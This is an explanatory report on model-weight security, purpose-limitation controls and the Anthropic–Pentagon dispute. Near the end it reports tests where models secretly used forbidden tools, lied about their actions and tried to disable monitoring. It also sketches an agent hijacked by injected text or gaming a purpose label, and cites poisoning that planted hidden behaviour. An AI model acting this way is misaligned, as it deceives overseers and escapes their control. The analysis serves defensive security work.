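The department answered that elected officials and the law should set the limits, not a vendor's terms of service. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, department spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the two bans would have restricted it very little in practice, and the argument was about who gets to decide. The department also had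 a practical worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the negotiations, said Anthropic had said that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation could reasonably object to that. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, likewise argues that a supplier of critical AI can't reserve control over lawful military uses.

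On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Within a week, Hegseth's department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The department was still negotiating a day after signing the designation, when Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

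### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August 2026. She found that it had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The 2010 law at issue in her court covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage military systems. Lin held that it was meant for covert acts, not for a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. She also pointed out that the government had first claimed Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then backed away from that claim when it became clear that Anthropic couldn't.

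The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the other designation, made under a 2018 supply-chain law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk in the continued use of Claude, and noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the majority's view, the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

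The refusals are the strongest part of the Pentagon's case, though at least one well-known example is weaker than it sounds. In Lin's account, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with them to fix the problem. Still, a developer shapes a model's behaviour in training, and a customer can't be certain beforehand what the model will decline to do. A developer that writes a limit only into the contract has to trust the customer, but if it trains the limit into the model, the customer can call the model unreliable.

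The two rulings leave the Pentagon's exclusion in force but not the wider ban. After a similar split between the courts in April, MeriTalk explained that defence contractors couldn't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, and that Anthropic could keep working with other agencies. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings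 that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic kept its two limits, but they no longer restrain the Pentagon, the customer they were written for. Hegseth had told the company that plenty of other vendors never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A developer can hold a powerful customer to permitted uses only if the customer can't easily get a comparable model without the limits. Winning in court wouldn't change that, because Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

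## What do security frameworks for model weights guard against?

Usage policies and account bans don't work against someone who has stolen a copy of the weights. Most of the vocabulary that companies and governments use for preventing such thefts comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It covers the theft, copying and imitation of weights, but not misuse of a model through its ordinary interface. Its framework therefore deals almost entirely with who can get the weights rather than what they want them for.

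### Five kinds of attacker

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real targets. Some are routine, such as exploiting outdated software. Others are more unusual, such as an armed break-in or a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. One group of vectors involves bribing or blackmailing employees or getting a spy hired.

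The report also ranks attackers in five classes by their resources. Experts scored how feasible each attack vector was for each class. A security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against one class, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that affect insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant groups of staff; access records for the weights |
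| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; access records that nobody can edit; searches for stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central copies; interfaces that resist copying; caps on authorised people; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how much data can leave; occasional integrity tests of employees; confidential computing, which hides the weights from the machine's operator |
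| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

The table includes insiders only from SL3. RAND warns that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, because that level wasn't designed to stop them. A developer at SL2 should have good records of which engineer opened the weights, but a determined engineer could probably still take the weights.

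RAND doesn't present the levels as a certifiable standard, and in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. The experts mostly agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

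### Running the model without being able to copy it

At SL3, even people with permission to work on the weights don't read them directly. They access them through software that makes copying difficult, and RAND suggests three ways to build it.

One safeguard is to offer only functions that the security team has certified. A user can send text and get text back, and a researcher training the model can send it data and receive the numbers needed to adjust it. Certifying functions is hard because even one that returns a single weight could let someone copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly.

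Another safeguard is to let researchers run any code near the weights but limit how much data comes out. RAND's example is a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 people having a quota. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, with nearly 3 trillion parameters, takes up almost 1.5 terabytes if a thief stores each parameter in 4 bits, which preserves decent performance. One researcher who used the whole quota for theft would need more than a century to copy it. Fifty researchers would need a little over two years, or less if they needed only part of the model, which RAND considers possible. RAND also suggests keeping total output below 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. Fifty full quotas would exceed that limit by about 40 times for this model, so a developer would have to choose between the two examples or make the quotas much smaller.

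The third is a room with an isolated network. Engineers can do whatever they want with the weights there because no cable or wireless link leads outside and guards keep out phones and storage devices. This suits work that needs the most flexibility, but it is expensive.

RAND also recommends that at most 100 people have the output-limited access, 50 have access to the isolated network and 20 be able to copy the weights. Permissions expire unless someone renews them. Anyone who needs a full copy, for example to equip a new data centre, must get approval each time from several people, including a senior executive. These limits were among the most disputed numbers in the report. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

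Some of these measures effectively limit the purposes the weights can be used for, though none requires software to determine why somebody wants them. An engineer using a copy-resistant interface can do nearly all the legitimate work on the model but can't take the weights away to sell, leak or work on at the weekend. The rule on full copies comes closer to an explicit purpose limit, since the people who approve a copy will presumably want to know what it is for.

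The interface does much less to limit what an insider asks the model to do. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of developers' internal models, frontier companies commonly keep "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards for testing and research. An employee could ask one of these to write malware without copying any weights. SL3 does include monitoring for dangerous requests and, for sufficiently capable models, rules out separate channels that avoid it. But a tester's requests for malware look much the same whether the tester is doing assigned work or intends to use the malware.

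Copy-resistant interfaces also hinder legitimate work, including research into whether models are safe. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, needs full access to the weights and so doesn't fit any of its three designs.

SL3's other measures against insiders are more conventional. The company runs background checks on all employees and screens those with access to the weights every six months. It tells staff that it monitors what they do with the weights, mainly to deter them. It also gives outside testers employee credentials and asks them to steal the model. This is probably the most informative measure, because it provides evidence of whether the others work.

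### Ideas are harder to lock up than files

A competitor may get much of the benefit of a model's weights from the methods used to produce them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND framework to cover these techniques and design know-how. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Stealing a few years of such improvements could save a rival a great deal of money and time.

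Weights are an enormous file that a company can keep in a few places, while an insight may be a paragraph long and exists in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. An output quota that would make stealing the weights take a century wouldn't delay someone who can explain the insight in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors, and the experts they consulted rated the human ones as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. Many leaks happen without an attacker in the usual sense, when an employee says too much at a conference.

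Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. It becomes stricter at the higher of their five insight security levels. This is closer to purpose limitation than most weight security, because access usually depends on what a person needs for a particular project. But compartmentalisation works only before someone learns the information. Software can't stop a researcher from using a remembered idea for something else, so the company has to rely on contracts and trade-secret law. Trade-secret law does forbid some uses, but the company can enforce it only after noticing and proving a leak.

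The measures become increasingly demanding at higher levels. At the fourth and fifth, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list shielded facilities, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second. That seems realistic because research depends on people talking to each other, but it leaves the insights without the insider-threat programme that begins at the third level.

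### What the developers commit to

Frontier developers publish safety policies that require more security as their models become more dangerous. These policies differ a good deal in how clearly they deal with insiders.

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of security and deployment measures first applied to Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The security measures aim to stop most thieves, including organised criminals and corporate spies, but not state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. They were originally meant to stop theft by Anthropic's own employees too, but on 14 May Anthropic narrowed this to "basic" insiders, excluding "sophisticated" and state-compromised ones.

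The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because Anthropic defines it by access rather than skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has access to systems that process model weights or can request such access for a limited time. Insiders without such access count as basic, even if they are skilled hackers. Excluding sophisticated insiders therefore leaves out the people best placed to steal the weights.

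Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security standard just before it had to meet it. Anthropic regarded the change as minor. Greenblatt replied that outsiders couldn't tell, because Anthropic hadn't said how many employees could get the relevant access, and a large share of the technical staff might qualify. The more serious objection was that hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic still promised to stop such criminals, but a company that can't stop its own engineers from stealing the weights may not be able to stop a criminal who has taken over an engineer's laptop.

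That objection seems right, and RAND likewise explains that measures against insiders also work against attackers posing as them. In Anthropic's defence, the exclusion limits what the company promises, but not necessarily what it does. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes limits on how much data can leave its network and a rule that machines run only approved programs. Both would hinder a thief with or without an employee's login. The network limits fall short of SL4, which requires hardware to enforce them.

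Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to rely more on published goals and regular risk reports than on fixed requirements. It now has a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose security section shows a clear gap between the company's current security and what it wants to achieve within about a year.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could substantially help people make biological weapons or carry out severe cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research. SL2 by definition doesn't cover insiders, so Google's recommendation for the most widely discussed kinds of misuse doesn't include stopping a malicious employee. Google's actual security may well be better than SL2, since the company has defended itself against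 state hackers for more than 15 years, but the policy doesn't commit it to that.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra safeguards for models that reach its "Critical" level of capability during development, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". *Closing the AI Security Gap* praises this as a rare acknowledgement that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it, but says details of the extra security are vague or missing, including how and when OpenAI would apply it. This makes it hard to say which insiders, if any, OpenAI excludes, whereas Anthropic's exclusion was clear enough for critics to object to.

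The same essay puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3 overall. It offers little support for this estimate, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's policy because SL3 is the level that is supposed to stop insiders. It also argues that companies should apply about SL4 security to internal models that are riskier than their best public model. Companies would first need a full inventory of their internal models, including variants that nobody has evaluated because nobody planned to release them.

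All three policies limit access to the weights, but none specifies what employees with access may use them for, beyond what the company's ordinary rules cover.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". A developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework.

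The law explicitly covers insiders, unlike some company policies. It doesn't set a minimum level of security, though, and the company decides which transfers to authorise. The law can therefore punish a company for failing to follow its stated precautions against theft by employees, but it doesn't stop management from sending the weights to a new partner for a new purpose. Its main effect may be to expose changes that companies would otherwise make quietly. A developer that materially modifies its framework has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so a company that dropped some insiders from its security standard a week before a launch would have to say why.

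The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the buildings and machines that hold them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can show that they comply. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused.

Signatories to the code must state which attackers, including insiders, their security should stop. For unreleased models, the security measures include a register of every device and location that stores the weights, regular checks on who has access, and background checks on people who could read or change them. Developers are also expected to harden the interfaces through which people and software reach the weights. Models less capable than one that anyone can already download are exempt, which makes sense because attackers could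 use the downloadable model instead.

Hardened interfaces are the closest the code comes to limiting purposes, and like RAND's, they do so indirectly. Neither the code nor SB 53 requires a developer to state in advance what its staff may do with the weights and then keep to it, which would be the equivalent of Article 5 of the GDPR.

### The October 2026 intrusion

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents entered through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists the systems as sales, human resources and IT. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and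 account details. It said the agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. *Pesquisadores acessam sistemas da Anthropic em 12 horas* (Batista, 2026) also reports that the agents could not reach the conversations.

Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

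Anthropic's payroll system and model weights appear to be separate, as they should be under any of these frameworks. But an intrusion that got only as far as human resources is weak evidence of how secure the weights would be against a patient attacker who used the stolen messages to impersonate a colleague or identify the engineers with access. RAND treats the theft of weights as a chain of steps, and information about staff is useful in the early ones.

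The intrusion also reached salaries, customers' contact details and internal messages, which weight-security frameworks barely protect. Salaries and contact details are ordinary personal data, so the GDPR's purpose limit can apply to them. Internal messages can contain algorithmic insights. Anthropic can truthfully say that nobody touched the weights, but the messages may still have contained ideas that a rival would want. Similarly, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology.

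### Outside evaluators

Developers also give access to outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour and can do this better with more access. The EU's code commits signatories to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", though there is no agreement on how much is sufficient.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the think tank RUSI with Google's support, draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts to identify what could go wrong when outside evaluators get access to a model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish three depths of access. At the first, an evaluator can only send the model prompts. At the second, the evaluator can also see some of its internals or fine-tune it. At the third, the evaluator has everything,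 including the weights and training data. They find that every kind of access carries some risk. They rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest, because an evaluator who can retrain a model can remove its safeguards or plant a hidden behaviour.

One risk they list is "access persistence", where an evaluator's access stays active after the agreed period and somebody exploits it. They rate this risk as high for evaluators who can change the model, those who work with its connected tools, and those with access to the computing infrastructure, where they think leftover access is hardest to notice and withdraw. Oddly, they give no rating for an evaluator who can still read the weights after finishing the work. Perhaps they assumed that a thief would need to get in only once, but a forgotten login gives a thief more chances to do so.

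The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Their evidence for persistence is thin. In their only example, a contractor left a folder containing guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models open to anyone on the internet. This was careless sharing rather than an evaluator keeping access too long. Forgotten accounts are a common problem in corporate security, so the risk is plausible, but the paper doesn't show how often it occurs at AI companies.

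They recommend that credentials expire automatically, that developers look for dormant evaluation accounts, and that contracts say when access ends and require evaluators to destroy the data. They also recommend purpose limitation by name. Evaluators should ask only for the access that a particular evaluation needs, and developers should make it technically difficult to extract anything more. A contract can add limits on use, such as a ban on logging a model's answers to train another model.

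The rule that evaluators may open only what the agreed test requires is the clearest purpose limit in any of the frameworks, and it is easier to apply to evaluators than to employees. Unlike an engineer's job, an evaluation has a stated question and an end date, so the developer can tell fairly precisely when the purpose has run out. But a developer can also use the rule to keep evaluators away from awkward areas, and evaluators restricted in this way are less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to test for. Hurel and colleagues recognise this, and say that access should still be adequate for the evaluation.

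These remedies would miss cases like one from April 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a group from an online forum had used a member's credentials to access Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released to only a few dozen organisations. The member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group located the model partly from details leaked in a breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI. It reportedly got in on the day Anthropic announced the release, and used the model regularly, though not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the group still had access at the time.

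The group gained use of the model but not its weights, so a copy-resistant interface would have made no difference. An expiry date wouldn't have helped either if the contractor's employee was still supposed to be testing the model. The credentials were valid, but the people using them had nothing to do with the evaluation Anthropic had issued them for.

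## How can a company enforce purpose limits in its own systems?

The forum group that got into Claude Mythos Preview had a valid login, and most access checks require only that. Purpose-based access control also requires a declared purpose for each request. The company attaches permitted purposes to its data, and the software grants a request only if the declared purpose is one of them.

### An imaginary bookseller

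In *Hippocratic Databases* (2002), Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues at IBM outlined a database that enforces purpose limits, and named it after the doctors' oath of confidentiality. In their example of an online bookseller, each customer's record lists the purposes the customer agreed to. Alice agrees only to the purchase, so the database deletes her order after a month. Bob also wants recommendations, so it keeps his for ten years. A table sets out which staff and programs may read each field for each purpose, and every query must include a purpose tag.

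Mallory, a dishonest employee in customer service, sends a query tagged "purchase" that asks for credit card numbers. The database rejects the query because only the program that charges the cards may read that field for purchases. Mallory then asks for the email addresses of all registered customers. Customer service reads email addresses every day to answer questions about orders, so the database allows this query.

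To catch misuse of a purpose tag, Agrawal and colleagues would compare each query with what the same kind of user normally asks for under that tag. If customer service usually looks up only customers with unfinished orders, and fewer than 1,000 records a day, a request for the whole customer list would stand out before the database returned any results. A thief could still take a few hundred addresses a day from open orders, so they also suggest adding fake customers to the database. Any mail sent to a fake customer's address would then reveal a leak.

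### The purpose tree

Byun, Bertino and Li (2005) formalized the purpose check in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*. They arranged a company's purposes in a tree, with "general purpose" at the top and branches such as administration, shipping and marketing. Marketing divides into direct marketing, where the company contacts its own customers, and third-party marketing.

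Each piece of data carries a set of allowed purposes, A, and a set of prohibited ones, P. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree. Prohibiting a purpose blocks everything below it and everything above it. A request with purpose *p* passes only if

*p* ∈ A↓ and *p* ∉ P↕,

where A↓ means the allowed purposes and everything below them, and P↕ means the prohibited purposes and everything above or below them. If the two sets conflict, the prohibition wins.

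Suppose a customer's address can be used for "general purpose" but not for third-party marketing, and a clerk requests it for administration. The system grants the request because administration is below "general purpose", which puts it in A↓, and on a different branch from third-party marketing, which keeps it out of P↕.

A colleague then asks for the same address for marketing. Marketing also lies below general purpose, but it is directly above third-party marketing, so the request fails. It fails even if the colleague only wanted to send a newsletter, because permission for "marketing" would also cover passing the address to another company. If the colleague asks again for direct marketing, the request passes. The rule therefore encourages staff to name a narrow purpose, which is what CNIL wants companies to do when they collect data.

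### The requester's own word

A purpose check is reliable only if the system has the correct purpose for each request. In *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, Byun and Li consider three ways to determine it. Staff can state their purpose, but then the privacy of the data depends entirely on their honesty. The company can register a purpose for each program, which works for one that prints shipping labels but not for one that reads data for many reasons. The system can also infer the purpose from the circumstances. For example, a shipping clerk who opens an address in the shipping program during working hours is probably shipping something. However, Byun and Li think it is hard to infer purposes both accurately and quickly.

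They choose to have users state their purpose, and they check whether each user is allowed to state it. In their example, only members of the email marketing team who handle service updates may give service updates as their purpose, and only between nine and five.

This stops people from declaring a reason they aren't authorised to use, but an authorised person can still declare it falsely. The engineer who looked up an acquaintance's conversations had clearance to repair faults, and would have declared "fault repair".

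A company can make a declared purpose harder to fake by tying it to something the requester doesn't control. If staff can open a conversation only through a fault report filed by its owner, an engineer who wants to read an acquaintance's conversation needs a report from that acquaintance. An engineer who forges one leaves a false record that somebody may find later. This suits support and repair work, which starts with a complaint, but works much less well for research, because a researcher studying why a model refuses harmless questions doesn't know beforehand which conversations will matter.

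### Ink in a lake

Byun and Li's system also stops controlling data once it has granted a request, and they say they aren't concerned with where information flows afterwards. An analyst with a valid reason to read customer records can save a summary of them in a new table. Unless someone labels that table, the next reader can use it for anything.

In 2021, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team wrote in an internal document that the company couldn't confidently promise "we will not use X data for Y purpose", although regulators expected such promises. They compared users' data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake, and asked how anyone could put the ink back in the bottle. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, published the document in April 2022.

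Facebook had earlier suggested friends and targeted advertisements using phone numbers that people gave it to secure their accounts. It stopped after Gizmodo and a group of academics caught it.

A Facebook spokesperson told Motherboard that the document didn't describe all of the company's controls, so it couldn't show that the company was breaking the law. Two employees Facebook made available accepted that it didn't have technical control over every piece of data, but said that some data carried a flag recording that the user had opted out of advertising. Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties thought the document showed "the absence of any data protection".

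Ryan's reading goes somewhat too far, since a company can follow a rule through manual reviews even if its software doesn't enforce it. But if Facebook's engineers didn't know where the data went, it's hard to see how the company could have demonstrated its compliance, as the GDPR requires. A former employee pointed out that the disorder also helped the company, because it could plausibly say it didn't know what data it had.

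### Policy Zones

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has described software called Policy Zones that attaches a label to data and makes the label follow the data wherever programs send it.

Meta (2024) explains how it enforces purpose limits using the example of banana data, which staff may use for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread. An engineer labels the banana database. When a web request reads from the database and writes to two unlabelled logs, the system flags both writes. The engineer labels one log and deletes the code that sends banana data to the other. At first the system only records violations, so that a new rule doesn't break a product. Once engineers have resolved the violations, they switch the system to blocking. If somebody later adds code that writes banana data to an unlabelled place, the write fails.

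Meta's approach is based on information flow control, an old idea from military computing in which anything derived from a secret file is also secret. Meta requires derived data to be at least as restricted as its source.

Meta (2025) gives a more realistic example, using records of when messages arrived and whether delivery succeeded, but not what they said. A daily job counts the messages each user sent and saves the counts in a new table. Before the job runs, the system works out from the query that the new table will draw on labelled records, and it blocks the job unless the table has the messaging label too. If the purpose is clear from the context, the system may add the label itself. Otherwise the engineer gets an error message with suggested fixes.

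Meta's Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets and examines tens of millions of data flows a day. These figures don't measure how many improper uses of data get past its checks.

Connecting the system to Meta's other software also took years, and enforcing one complicated rule can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. The checks used far too much computing power until Meta made them ten times more efficient. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025) describes three early designs that Meta had to rework. One passed policies automatically from service to service, another used a single policy for every privacy requirement, and the third put all the checks at one point in front of each data store. A frontier developer would have an easier time than Meta did because it has fewer old systems to repair, but only if it starts before its own data lake grows large.

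### How data lose their labels

If every table derived from messaging data takes on the messaging label, the label soon spreads to tables that reveal nothing about anyone's messages, and staff can't do ordinary work with them. Engineers call this label creep. Meta therefore allows "reclassification", which stops the label from passing to an output that is no longer sensitive. For example, the worldwide total of messages sent on a given day doesn't reveal anything about any one person.

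Each label has its own rules for lifting its limit. Some allow this after a mathematical treatment such as differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to hide any individual's contribution. Others rely on routine review by human experts. Either way, somebody at Meta decides when the limit ends. A lenient reviewer could release data that still reveal a good deal, and the system would then treat them as unrestricted.

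Policy Zones tracks data well through database queries, but it is harder to tell which input went into which output when engineers process data with code in general-purpose programming languages. Meta still handles some of this processing by keeping the data physically apart, the older and clumsier method that Policy Zones was meant to replace. Labels are also lost when an employee reads a figure on the screen and types it into an email.

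Finally, Meta controls the central configuration that lists the purposes each label allows. When it decided to use people's conversations with its AI to choose advertisements, it added a purpose. Software like Policy Zones would enforce a new list as reliably as the old one.

### Labels on training data

Meta uses the same labels when it trains models. A training job takes on the labels of the data it reads and passes them to the model it produces. In Meta's example, a spam filter trained on message records carries the messaging label, and so does any later model that engineers build from it. Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) describes a similar check on data from the company's AI glasses. Meta traces wearers' requests to the assistant as they move from its web servers to its data warehouse, then to each training job and the saved models it produces.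 A job that uses this data starts only if all its training data are permitted for the job's purpose.

A frontier developer would probably gain more from copying this than anything else Meta describes. Removing a dataset before training takes almost no effort, but getting personal data out of a finished model is costly, as Biega and Finck describe. If the support chats in the earlier example had carried a "support only" label, the training job would have stopped, and someone would have had to run the compatibility test before overriding the block.

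A spam filter has one purpose, though, and Meta gives each model a "type" that records its purpose. A general-purpose model that inherited the restrictions on all its sources would have the same problem as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule, because hardly any use would satisfy every restriction. The developer would have to leave out the restricted data or reclassify the finished model as unrestricted. So labels can control what goes into a general-purpose model, but they do little to limit its use.

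Meta's training checks cover which datasets a job reads, but not what the model learns from them. Engineers can override the labels the system infers.

### Approvals, time limits and records

Few people need the weights file, and they need it rarely, so a company can use slower checks on it than on data. With two-party authorisation, an engineer who wants to copy the weights to a new group of servers states the reason, and a colleague has to agree before the system grants access. Anthropic included two-party authorisation for access to weights among its ASL-3 measures. In 2024, OpenAI described an internal service, AccessManager, that requires several approvals for access to the storage that holds weights. The permission lapses if nobody renews it.

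Because a second person has to believe the declared purpose before approving a request, a thief needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. Carelessness is the more likely problem, since someone who approves thirty requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them. RAND's limit on how many people may copy the weights would help by keeping the requests few enough to read.

Time limits on access suit tasks with a definite end, such as moving a model to a new data centre, but they do little to stop an engineer from taking the model file while the permission is still valid.

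Access records are useful only if the people they describe can't edit them unnoticed. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a short digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry makes every later fingerprint wrong. An administrator with enough access could recalculate all the fingerprints to hide a change. The usual defence is to regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside the company, who would notice if the history changed. Even then, the log records only the reason someone gave for access, and can't show whether it was true.

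Developers should apply these controls to changes as well as to copying. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend access controls and tamper-proof logs because an insider might alter a model rather than steal it. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters. A system that watches only for copying wouldn't detect someone adding those documents. Banerjee and Aarne also want auditable records of where training data came from, similar to the tracing Meta already does for privacy.

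### Proof for people outside the company

The company's own administrators run all these controls and could switch them off. Confidential computing can reduce that power, because the processor keeps a program's memory encrypted so that the machine's operator can't read it. It works together with remote attestation, in which the hardware fingerprints the software loaded when the machine starts and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the chip. Someone elsewhere can check the signature, compare the fingerprint with a list of approved software, and refuse to send data if either check fails.

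Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Before sending a request, the phone checks that the servers can prove they run software listed in a public log, then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. Apple can add to the log but can't secretly change existing entries. It publishes the software for researchers to inspect, gives its staff no way to log in remotely to a running server, and designed the servers to keep nothing from a request after answering it.

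The phone gets proof that it is talking to the published software, and researchers can check what that software does. Apple therefore can't easily use a request for anything except answering it, which is a strong purpose limit. But Apple makes the chips that sign the proof, so users still have to trust its hardware. The system also doesn't restrict what Apple does with the model itself.

Meta built a similar service for WhatsApp in 2025, called Private Processing, which runs on processors from AMD and Nvidia. Google followed that November with Private AI Compute, which runs on its own chips, and had the security consultancy NCC Group review it. In both cases the proof again goes mainly to the user's device and concerns the user's data. A developer that ran its whole chatbot this way could no longer train on the conversations, read them to detect abuse or use them to sell advertising. This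 helps explain why companies have used the technique only for particular features.

A developer that runs its model in another company's data centre wants proof of what software will handle the weights. It can send the model encrypted and release the key only to a machine that attests to running approved software. The data centre's staff can then run the model but not copy it. If the approved software is a copy-resistant interface of the kind RAND recommends, the developer's own engineers can't copy the weights from that machine either. But they could approve different software unless an outsider controlled the list of approved software or held part of the key.

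Google Cloud already sells a form of purpose-based access control for customers' data. Under its Key Access Justifications, a customer can keep the encryption key with another company, and each request to use the key comes with a reason, such as customer support or a demand from a third party. The customer can refuse the request, but must trust Google to give the true reason. A regulator or auditor could in principle hold a key to model weights in the same way, but it would have to answer requests quickly enough not to delay the developer's daily work.

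The hardware has weaknesses too. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys, which an attacker could use to pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. The attack requires physical access to the server, but the people who run a data centre have that access, and confidential computing is supposed to exclude them.

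Attestation also identifies the software, not the user's intentions, so it won't stop an employee who asks the model for malware.

### AI agents with staff permissions

Suppose the engineer investigating why a chatbot loses the middle of long conversations gives the job to an AI agent. The agent works under the engineer's login, so it can open whatever the engineer can. When the system asks for a purpose, the agent truthfully enters "fault repair". A person might have opened three conversations, but the agent opens four hundred because it works quickly and nobody told it to stop. One of those conversations might contain text written to trick the agent into sending the others elsewhere. The agent may also learn that requests labelled "fault repair" succeed and use the label for everything, so that the label grants access without showing why the data is needed.

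*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations should treat AI models with authorised access as potential insiders. The paper focuses on the US government, where the military's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users and staff can build agents that work with sensitive unclassified data. Most official definitions of an insider refer to a person, so insider-threat programmes may not cover software. In tests, models have secretly used tools they weren't supposed to have, lied about their actions and tried to disable monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues accept that such tests don't show how a deployed model will act. They recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if both fail.

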